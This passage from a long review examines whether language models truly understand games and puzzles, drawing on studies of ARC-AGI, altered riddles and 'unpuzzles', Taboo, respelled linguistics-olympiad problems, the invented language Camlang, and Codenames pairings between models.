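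GPT-4 did well on the ordinary version but not much better than guessing on the altered one. It could usually identify the positions of the swapped pieces, so it had registered the change but failed to work out the consequences. One would expect this if much of its apparent skill with openings came from having read many of them.

The result counts somewhat less against GPT-4 than it seems to. A human player would also be slower with the pieces swapped and might call a knight move to f3 legal out of habit, though a competent player who checked the board should get nearly all of the questions right. GPT-4 also came before the training in written reasoning that helped later models so much at Connections, and working step by step ought to help a model check a move against a changed board. The finding is now mostly of historical interest, as an example of how a model fails when it relies on familiar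 moves.

Later researchers, such as Ma and colleagues in *KOR-Bench*, wrote whole sets of new rules so that models could rely less on games they already knew. Researchers can go further and not tell the player the rules at all.

### Games that come without rules

Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to test for skills that a system couldn't have picked up beforehand. A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A second version followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 for one from the second.

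People solve most of these puzzles but miss many. *H-ARC* (2024) reports average scores of 76.2% on the training puzzles of the first version and 64.2% on its public evaluation puzzles, although 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person within three attempts. The foundation's website gives an average of 60% for the second version, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it isn't clear which puzzles this covers. ARC Prize's *Results* list scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 of 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. The models are tested on a separate set of unpublished puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but the leading models now score well above the average person.

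These scores don't show that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, because the puzzles may now be familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. The prompt it used to test Google's Gemini 3 contained only grids of digits and didn't name the benchmark, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits.

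The puzzles also don't require broad abilities. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version. The winner of the 2025 competition, a system built on a model with 4 billion weights, scored 24% on the private puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, tests play much more directly. It consists of 135 small video games, only 25 of which are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explain only how to submit a move. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

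The designers kept out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked the games against one another for novelty, and treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check is a practical use of the program lengths in Chollet's formula.

The score rewards players for learning quickly. If a is the number of actions that the model needs to finish a level and h is the human baseline, the model gets

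(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count as actions.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone could solve each one, and an average person would score well below 100%. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that this method guarantees people a high score while penalizing any model that does slightly worse. That criticism seemed fair when ARC Prize was comparing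 100% for people with less than 1% for models, but it has mattered less since the models caught up.

At launch, the best score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and, on 96% of levels, had used fewer actions than the median person tested. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of what was happening.

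These high scores depend on what the model may carry from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes that it chooses to write. In the other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, the model's reasoning also carries over, and the software condenses it when it gets too long. Faisal gives the standard scores for the newest models:

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
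|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had pressed for the change, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize answered that it used one standard method, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

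The scores with reasoning kept seem more appropriate for comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers why they made their last move. Removing a model's earlier reasoning tests how well it writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but not the one in question.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can play only the games they have read about. No text in a model's pre-training explained these games, most of which the foundation has never published. Developers may have trained their models on thousands of lookalikes after March, as the foundation thinks they did with the earlier versions, but narrow preparation doesn't seem to help much beyond the games it targets. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to write supporting software for Claude Opus 4.6 with a few of the public games in mind. One such program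 raised the model's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The designers deliberately made the unpublished games unlike the public ones, so preparation broad enough to give nearly 100% on them would be hard to distinguish from a general ability to work out rules.

Some language models lack this ability. An October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the second version and 5.81% on the third, and Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% and 10.05%. Evidence about GPT-6 Astra doesn't carry over to models like these.

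ARC-AGI-3 contains no words, so it can't show whether a model understands them. It is relevant only to the claim that a model's skill at games comes from having read how to play them. A word game could test both. In the reversed Codenames described earlier, the guesser has to pick the words least related to the clue. If the tester didn't mention the reversal, then to do well the guesser would have to infer it from which guesses scored, and also judge how the words are related.

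### Stating a rule and keeping it

A model that has read the rules can usually state them, but it may not follow them. Hendrycks and colleagues found this in GPT-3 with the order of operations in arithmetic. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for the same pattern, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed about 40% of the time to write an example of it or edit a text into one. Its error rate for sorting examples from non-examples was 55%, on a scale where random guessing would score 100%.

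In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, agreed that the word didn't rhyme. A person might also choose the wrong word, but someone who understood rhyme and noticed the mistake would normally fix it. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a "potemkin", because the model passed a test that would show understanding in a person but failed to apply the concept.

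How much the 40% counts against the models depends on what people would score. People who can define a rhyme scheme can probably also use it, but plenty of students can define an equilibrium in game theory and then fail to find one. The models were also from 2024 and early 2025, and most answered without written reasoning. Still, the gap between defining a concept and using it is real. It also weakens Barrie and Törnberg's argument, because a model that can state the best move in a coordination game may not be using that knowledge when it plays.

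Taboo makes it possible to measure rule-keeping and clue-giving separately. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested two small open models on 194 cards from the Italian edition. Besides the forbidden words on each card, the researchers counted any word from the same root as a violation. When the models didn't know which words were forbidden, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions happened to be legal. Once the prompt listed the words, the figures were much higher:

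| Player | Descriptions that kept the rule |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, with written reasoning | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without written reasoning | 72.2% |
| People, after time to think | 97.5% |
| People, speaking spontaneously | 82.1% |

Both rows for gpt-oss-20b used the same weights, so the model had read the same material about Taboo in each. The 25-point difference comes from whether it could check its wording before answering. People also make more mistakes when they speak without preparing. On rule-keeping alone, a small model that reasons in writing does about as well as a careful person.

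The models were far worse than people at getting the word across. The study's eight participants guessed the target from the models' descriptions 31% of the time. They guessed it from one another's descriptions 85% of the time when the describer had prepared and 95% when the describer spoke spontaneously. The spontaneous figure is partly due to conversation, because those players could adjust as they went along. The prepared descriptions are therefore the fairer comparison, and the gap is still 54 percentage points.

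Obeying the rule doesn't fully explain this gap. In another condition, software blocked the models from producing the forbidden words. People then guessed 38% of the targets, compared with 23% when the models were only told to avoid the words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given the instruction becomes too cautious and leaves out useful information, while a blocked model has to find a more precise paraphrase. Even at 38%, the models' descriptions were much less useful than a person's. These two models knew the rules of Taboo and mostly followed them, but they were bad at judging what would make a person think of the word, which is the part of the game that requires functional understanding.

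The two models did even worse as guessers. Gemma's most likely answer was never the target a person had described, and the target was among its top ten answers in at most 30% of cases. The measure was harsh because the researchers used the model's next-token prediction immediately after the description, without letting it generate any reasoning first.

Larger models may well give better clues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described ten of the cards that the human players had described, and Gemma guessed about as well from their descriptions as from the human ones. But ten cards is a very small sample, and nobody asked people to guess from the models' descriptions.

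## Puzzles with changed wording and puzzles never seen before

o1's results on the newest Connections grids showed that it wasn't recalling whole solutions. But the best-known riddles, puns and brainteasers are old and appear all over the internet, so models may have memorized them. Researchers therefore edit the old ones, since a player who has only memorized a puzzle will struggle when it changes, or write puzzles in languages that models can't have learned.

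### Two ways to edit a riddle

"What has hands but can't clap?" is a children's riddle, and the answer is a clock. A player could work this out by thinking of other things that people call hands, or could just remember it. Two kinds of edit help to tell these players apart:

| Version | Question | Right answer | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What has hands but can't clap? | A clock | A clock |
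| New wording, same task | Which household object has hands, though it will never applaud? | A clock | None stored |
| Similar wording, new task | What has hands and can clap? | A person | A clock |

A player who relies on recall should do worse on the second version, because the familiar text is gone. The third version is the easiest for anyone who reads it properly, since "hands" has its ordinary meaning. A player who still answers "a clock" may have recognised the riddle without noticing that the question changed. Association could also lead to this mistake, because the first and third versions share nearly all their words. The answer is therefore evidence that the player didn't use functional understanding on that question, but it doesn't always show which shortcut the player used.

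### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 well-known logic puzzles and called them "unpuzzles". One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

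They can't, but the proof takes some thought:

1. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2.
2. The difference between any two counts therefore stays the same or changes by 3.
3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, so the difference between them would be 0.
4. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and no series of changes by 3 can turn any of these into 0.

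The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. Someone who has never heard of the proof can see this at once.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. These are six of them:

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
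| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The researchers also checked the solutions for traces of the original puzzles. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of those 38 were wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly.

On the chameleon puzzle, o1 got the right answer through faulty reasoning. It checked the remainders as in the original proof, found that they no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and concluded that this was possible. An outcome that the remainders allow can still be impossible for some other reason. But o1 applied the old argument correctly to the new numbers, so it had recalled a method rather than an answer. A student who had just learned the proof might reason the same way.

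To check whether the models could do the easy reasoning, Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the unpuzzles new stories. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. All nine models in this test did better with the new stories. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o1's from 50% to 59%. The models could often do the reasoning, then, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle made them fail more often.

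Resemblance can't explain all the errors, because o1 still got 41% of the new stories wrong. Some of the questions may be less obvious than the researchers thought, and testing ordinary people would have shown whether they were. The effect was also weaker in the strongest model, o3, which scored 75% on the unpuzzles and 73% on the originals in this set of 64 puzzles.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that the problem persisted. Nine models solved 84.9% of genuine riddles on average, but only 50.7% of altered ones that called for a more literal answer. The researchers measured memorisation by how closely each model could reproduce a riddle's text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. With each step up the memorisation scale, the odds of solving the altered version fell by about a quarter.

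This is better evidence of recall than a drop in score. If the altered riddles were merely confusing, they should also have confused models that didn't know the originals. But an average over nine models doesn't show how the best of them did, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that differences between models could be large.

### Puns with the joke taken out

A pun depends on two meanings at once, so changing one word can destroy it. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, start from sentences such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". They replaced the last word in four ways:

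- "wyvern", which is close in meaning to "dragon"
- "prolong", which is close in meaning to "drag on"
- "brag gone", which sounds similar but makes no sense
- "tick", which is a random word

They did this to 200 puns and asked seven models whether each result contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 59% of the sentences like the one with "prolong" and 33% of those like the one with "brag gone". Random guessing would have scored 50%. The models were right about at least 80% of a set of random sentences, so they weren't simply calling every sentence a pun.

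A second test used sentences that follow common pun patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In the older collection that Zangari and Marcuzzo started from, 171 of the 173 test sentences with one of six such patterns were puns, so a model could score well there by recognising the pattern. They built a new set of 1,200 sentences, half of which had the pattern but no pun, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." DeepSeek's R1 identified 98.3% of the real puns, but it also labelled more than 40% of the other sentences as puns. Association explains this better than recall does, because R1 had no stored answer for a newly written sentence and seems to have reacted to its pattern.

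Results on the edited puns are harder to interpret. Replacements related to the missing word in sound or meaning generally misled the models more than random ones did, and Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models were repairing the pun without saying so. A person who reads "brag gone" may also hear "drag on" and call the sentence a bad pun. But the models' explanations were often poor. Native English speakers checked 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found 66 in which the sentence didn't support a meaning GPT-4o gave it. In 50, GPT-4o claimed wordplay between words that don't sound enough alike.

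The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. Nobody seems to have published scores on these puns for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models make the same mistakes.

### Misreadings and typing errors

People fall for altered questions too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it doesn't prove that these people don't know who Moses was. Similarly, a model that answers "a clock" may understand the word "hands" but fail to use that understanding. People usually answer such questions quickly, which helps excuse their mistakes. The models trained to reason in writing had time to check the wording, but they still gave the solution to the original puzzle about a fifth of the time.

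A model might also detect the changed word but answer the original riddle because it treats the change as a mistake. Someone who sends a chatbot a famous riddle with one word changed has quite possibly mistyped or misremembered it, and developers train chatbots to be helpful, which can include answering the question the user probably meant.

The results on the new story about football fans can't rule out the possibility that models take the changed wording for a typing error. A model that suspects an error in a famous puzzle has no reason to suspect one in a new story, so it should do better on the new story, just as a model misled by recall should. The link with memorisation in *The Riddle Riddle* doesn't rule it out either, because a model has to know the original riddle to think that the user got it wrong. A better test would tell the model that every word is intended. If it still answered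 the original riddle, a suspected typing error couldn't explain the answer. The models' own solutions provide some evidence against this explanation. A helpful assistant that noticed a likely mistake would normally mention it, but Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the old solution without acknowledging any difference.

Whatever the cause, the drop in score was partial. A model that could only recall should get almost none of the unpuzzles right, and o1 got more than half. A simple calculation gives an idea of how often recall took over. Let r be the share of unpuzzles on which a model gives a stale answer, and suppose that these answers are always wrong. Let w be its accuracy on the rest. Then

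accuracy on unpuzzles = (1 − r) × w

The versions with new stories require the same reasoning without the familiar text, so they provide an estimate of w. For o1, 0.50 = (1 − r) × 0.59, so r is about 15%. It is about 37% for GPT-4o and about 6% for o3. These figures are rough because they come from only 64 puzzles, but they are not far from the results of a direct check. The researchers read the solutions to all 97 unpuzzles and found that 23% of o1's and 32% of GPT-4o's were wrong and nearly identical to the original solution.

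Recall therefore made a minority of answers wrong, and the models worked out many of the others or found them in some other way. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that models use a mixture of memorised text, shortcuts and general methods. One absurd answer to an altered riddle, like those people post online, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually gets its answers.

### Language puzzles in a new spelling

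Edits that change only how a task looks avoid the problem of typing errors. Linguistics olympiads are contests in which school students figure out how an unfamiliar language works from a few sentences and their translations. The language may already be familiar to a model, however. When researchers removed the information needed to solve a Welsh problem, GPT-4o still correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales".

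Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, tried to take this advantage away. They took 82 problems from the British olympiad and consistently replaced letters with other letters, so that the text no longer looked like the language it came from. They had to choose the replacements carefully, because the rule that the solver needs often depends on the spelling. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one is right. The ending is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u.

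A new spelling can swap the pair e and i with the pair o and u, but splitting a pair destroys the pattern and may leave the problem with no solution. Experts listed the permitted changes for each problem. Two former olympiad medallists checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answer.

The best models scored around 59% on the original problems, and GPT-5 had the best score on the respelled ones, at 48%. Scores tended to drop more for widely spoken languages, at least among the harder problems. On one problem each in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, models lost close to 60 points on average.

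Respelling lowered scores by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that weren't online yet, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models had memorised the answers. Respelling probably kept them from using their knowledge of the languages. A Turkish speaker would lose the same advantage on a respelled Turkish problem, and that wouldn't show that they didn't understand Turkish.

Respelling also makes a problem harder for people who know nothing about the language. In a trial with 172 people who spoke only English, the average score was 21.7% on the original versions of six problems and 16.0% on the respelled ones. The participants had no knowledge of the languages to use in either version, so the strange spelling itself may have discouraged them, and those with respelled problems seem to have given up sooner. On the same problems, the scores of models that reason in writing fell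 about as much as people's did. The comparison is rough because only half of the participants did better than chance, but it suggests that losing a shortcut doesn't explain all of the models' 11-point drop.

GPT-5 also often solved a problem in one spelling and failed it in another, although both required the same reasoning. If each question counts only in the version on which the model did worst, its score falls to 29%.

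### An invented language

Changing the letters of a real language doesn't change its grammar, which a model may have read about. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* by inventing a language, Camlang, with a grammar book in English and a dictionary of 1,511 entries. Its features all exist in real languages, but no known language combines them in this way.

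A solver can translate little of Camlang with a dictionary alone. For example, the word "lichéwcymyśür" means "when you are answering". It has seven parts, and none of them appears in its dictionary form, because the sounds change where the parts meet. The solver has to use the grammar book to undo these changes before looking up the parts.

The test consists of 47 common-sense questions with six options each. One of them says that a child wants to survive and asks what he needs to do, and the right option is that he needs to eat. In English, such questions are easy for models:

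| Solver | English | Camlang |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 47% |
| o3 | 98% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 21% |
| Linguistics student | 91% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% |

Correct answers did not always show understanding. GPT-4o answered the question about the child correctly, although it recognised only one of the question's six words, the one for "what". It found that one word appeared in several options and picked "he needs to eat" because that option looked simple and direct. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the written explanations as well. Under their most lenient standard, a solver could skip steps but not misread the question or the options. GPT-5 scored 30% by that standard, and the student scored 68%.

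A solver can use word associations to guess answers even in a language that no one has ever used, where recall can't help. For example, a solver who looks up "child", "survive" and "eat" can guess how they go together while ignoring the grammar. GPT-5's 47% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the checked explanations are more informative than the score.

The human score comes from one person, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford who spent about 11 minutes on each question. Most people would probably do worse. The participants in the respelling trial all had degrees, and they averaged 19% on problems the researchers had chosen as relatively easy, though they had no grammar book and had to work out the rules themselves. The comparison shows that a person with some training can learn to read Camlang from the two books, and that the best models of August 2025 mostly couldn't.

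### The 2026 linguistics olympiad

No scores for the newest models on Camlang or the respelled problems seem to have appeared yet. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad in Bucharest, where 255 contestants had six hours to solve five problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, tested language models on the same problems. The organisers had kept the problems secret until the contest, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The olympiad's jury marked the solutions of five systems the same way it marks students' solutions, giving points for explaining the rules as well as for the answers. The jury didn't know which model had written each solution.

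Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 required for a gold medal, and would have come fourth. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The other three systems, which used smaller models, did worse than half of the contestants.

The 2025 conclusion that models can't work out an unfamiliar language therefore no longer holds for at least the best models. The olympiad doesn't replace a new test on Camlang, because it used real languages in their usual spelling. Sánchez and colleagues found that the models knew something about these languages, but that this knowledge didn't explain how they solved the problems. In a separate competition for small models on the same problems, extra training on past olympiad problems didn't help.

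The jury noticed that students usually found one compact set of rules that covered a whole problem, while models went from question to question and sometimes explained the same feature of the language in two contradictory ways. This is partly because the set-up asked for a separate explanation with every question. But a solver who has understood what an ending means shouldn't need two incompatible explanations of it. Even the strongest models missed some broad patterns that students had found, so a model can earn a gold-medal score despite gaps in functional understanding that appear only when someone reads its explanations.

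### Answers that no training text contained

A model can't recall an answer that wasn't in its training text. Claude Opus 4.8's gold-medal score on secret problems therefore refutes the claim that models can only retrieve answers, even if the model had learned useful methods from older problems. The score doesn't show whether words mean anything to a model, because solvers of these problems mostly match pieces of an unfamiliar language with English words, which they could do without connecting either language to anything outside the text.

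## Models paired with copies of themselves and with other models

A Codenames board dealt at random is almost certainly new, so a model can't win by recalling an old game. But a clue only works if the partner follows it, and two players who learned the same associations from the same text have an advantage whether or not they understand the words. Researchers can test for this advantage by changing a model's partner.

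### Thirty pairings at Codenames

In the full game, two teams share a board of 25 words. Nine words belong to the team that goes first, eight to the other team and seven to neither. The last word is the assassin, and a team that picks it loses at once. Each team has a clue-giver and a guesser. After each clue, the guesser must pick at least one word and may pick up to one more than the number in the clue. A wrong pick ends the turn. The first team to find all its words wins.

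For most of their pairings, Stephenson and colleagues used a simpler version in which a single team tries to find its nine words. The score is the number of turns taken, so lower is better, and a loss counts as 25. Every loss in this version came from picking the assassin. They tried 30 pairings, each on the same 100 boards. These are nine of them:

| Clue-giver | Guesser | Average score | Games lost |
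|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | GloVe | 5.24 | 0% |
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 6.81 | 0% |
| Word2Vec | GloVe | 12.35 | 22% |
| GloVe | Word2Vec | 12.21 | 24% |
| o1-preview | o1-preview | 8.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 10.58 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | 9.81 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.01 | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 12.34 | 30% |

The best pair was two copies of a GloVe player, a program whose only information about each word is a list of numbers. The pair did better than o1-preview, the best language model, mainly because o1-preview sometimes picked the assassin. In the games it won, o1-preview needed 5.93 turns on average. The two GloVe players never picked a wrong word in 100 games, but this was guaranteed in advance and so isn't evidence of skill.

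### Why players with the same word vectors never make a mistake

Let s(c, w) be the similarity between a clue c and a board word w, measured by the cosine of their vectors. A turn goes like this:

1. The clue-giver looks for a clue c and a group of n team words such that c is more similar to every word in the group than to any other word left on the board.
2. It announces c and n.
3. The guesser ranks the words on the board by their similarity to c. It has the same vectors, so it gets the same ranking, and the top n words are exactly the clue-giver's group.
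4. It picks those n words, and all of them are right.

The same thing happens every turn, so the pair can't pick a wrong word. The clue-giver only has to find a suitable clue each time, even if it covers just one word, and a large vocabulary makes that easy.

In an example with invented two-number vectors, the clue "Hogwarts" has the vector (1, 0), and the clue-giver wants the guesser to pick SPELL and LION.

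| Word | Clue-giver's vector | Similarity to clue | Other guesser's vector | Similarity to clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | (4, 3) | 0.80 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| LION | (3, 4) | 0.60 | (5, 12) | 0.38 |
| LEMON | (5, 12) | 0.38 | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| SINK | (0, 1) | 0.00 | (0, 1) | 0.00 |

A guesser that uses the same vectors as the clue-giver picks SPELL and LION. The other guesser also picks SPELL but then picks LEMON, and the team loses if LEMON is the assassin.

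A guesser can benefit from sharing the clue-giver's associations without having identical vectors. Suppose the two players' similarities never differ by more than ε. The guesser might then rate a target up to ε lower than the clue-giver does and some other word up to ε higher, so the clue is still safe if the clue-giver's lowest-rated target is more than 2ε above its highest-rated other word. In the example the gap is about 0.22, so the clue would still work with differences of up to about 0.11. Stephenson and colleagues had a third program that joined the GloVe and Word2Vec vectors end to end. As a guesser, it averaged 5.42 with GloVe's clues, nearly as good as GloVe itself, but 10.64 with Word2Vec's.

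The proof never mentions meaning, and it holds even if the similarities are random numbers, provided both players have the same ones. Suppose they share a table with a random number for each combination of 50,000 possible clues and the board words. The chance that the seven highest numbers for a given clue all belong to the team's nine words is

C(9,7) / C(25,7) = 36 / 480,700

or about 1 in 13,400, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 50,000 clues to try, the clue-giver should find three or four that work on a typical board. It gives one of them with the number 7, and the guesser finds seven words. Two team words and 16 others remain. About one clue in 153 puts those two on top, so the pair nearly always finishes on its second turn. No pair in the experiment ever won in fewer than four.

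A perfect score in self-play therefore doesn't require understanding, or even sensible associations. The clues from the random table would be meaningless to anyone without a copy of the table.

### Different language models as partners

Stephenson and colleagues tried every pairing of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The four identical pairs averaged 10.5 and the twelve mixed pairs averaged 10.9, a difference about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's clues worked slightly better with Gemini as guesser than with another GPT-4o.

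This is evidence against a hypothesis in *GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) for why models did well at Codenames. After two friends lost two of three matches against teams of GPT models, Costarelli and colleagues suggested that the models are better at predicting how their teammates think because both come from the same underlying model, while two people have less in common. Three matches with one pair of people could never have established this. If having the same underlying model were the main advantage, replacing one player with another company's model should have worsened results by more than 0.4 turns.

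Pairing a language model with a copy of itself doesn't guarantee success, as pairing identical word vectors does. Two copies of GPT-4o picked more than two wrong words per game on average. The proof for word vectors requires both players to have the same similarities between words. Two copies of a language model don't, because they compute how words are related from everything in the prompt, and only the clue-giver's prompt lists the words by team. Some of GPT-4o's clues were also poor. It once gave "Picnic, 2" when its team still needed PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH, and the guesser picked PLATE and then JAM, which was wrong.

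Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, found a stronger example of copies failing together. They had each model play both roles against a programmed opponent that usually uncovered one of its own words per turn. On ten easy boards, all the words from a category, such as birds or kitchen utensils, belonged to the same team. On ten difficult boards, the categories were spread across both teams, the neutral words and the assassin. The seven models they examined in detail won every easy game they completed without formatting errors, but none had a win rate above 29% on the difficult boards. Identical vector players might also have been slow on the difficult boards, but they would never have picked a wrong word.

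Differences in self-play explain much of why language models look like robust partners and vector programs look brittle, which is roughly how Stephenson and colleagues describe their results. The vector programs' scores drop so far with a new partner mainly because their self-play is perfect by construction. The language models' scores don't fall much, partly because they weren't very good to start with. In absolute terms, the mixed language models (10.9) were only about 1.4 turns better than GloVe and Word2Vec together (12.3), and Claude's clues to GPT-4o did as badly as Word2Vec's to GloVe.

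Caution could also make a player look robust. Llama 3.1 gave clues for only 1.3 words on average, and almost any partner can follow a clue for one word. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because Word2Vec's clues to GloVe covered about as many words as GPT-4o's, and that pair lost 22% of its games, while GPT-4o's teams lost 10% to 17%.

Stephenson and colleagues didn't pair o1-preview, the strongest player, with other models because it cost too much to run. They also couldn't pair language models with vector programs, the partners most different from them, because those programs fail when a clue isn't in their vocabulary.

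### What a different model adds when the training data overlap

If a model also plays well with a different model, its success can't be explained by a private code that only its copies share, but it could still come from associations that both models learned from the same web pages, books and code. Word2Vec and GloVe also learned from ordinary English text and still failed as a team, so a common language isn't enough for players that only compare vectors. But language models were trained on far more text, much of it the same.

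A defender of the models can reply that people also rely on shared background. "Hogwarts" works as a clue between two friends because both know the books, and nobody concludes that they don't understand it. This reply is good but incomplete. The sceptic needs to show that models can communicate *only* with partners who share their background, and more games between similar models can't test that. Pairing models trained on texts that don't overlap, or replacing one model with a person, could test it. Nobody seems to have tried Codenames with models trained on separate texts.

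Many researchers still test models only with copies of themselves. In the clue-giving game in *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models played 105 games, always in teams of two copies of the same model. The winner of such a tournament may be the model that best understands its own clues.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models from Alibaba to give clues in a simplified Codenames, with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the guesser. The reward for a clue was the fraction of target words that Gemini found, minus the fraction of other words that it picked by mistake, with a further penalty for guesses that weren't on the board. A clue that made sense only to Qwen would therefore have earned little. But Gemini's weights stayed fixed during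 training, so the Qwen models could have learned clues that suit Gemini in particular. A clue-giver's score is weak evidence of how clear its clues are unless it has played with several different partners, preferably including some it didn't train with.

### Mixed teams at two other games

In Codenames, the guesser only has to pick from the words on the board. Pairs of different models did worse at a game in which players have to think of the same word without a list to choose from. In *Word Synchronization Challenge*, Cazalets and Dambre (2025) had two players each say a word, see the other's word and try again until they said the same one. Players had up to 20 rounds and couldn't reuse words.

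| Players | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with itself | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini with itself | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with itself | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o mini | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o mini | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |

Each mixed pair did worse than its weaker model did when paired with a copy of itself, even though all three models came from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 75% with a copy of itself to 50% with a much better model. The samples were small, with 20 games for each identical pair and 40 for each mixed pair, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

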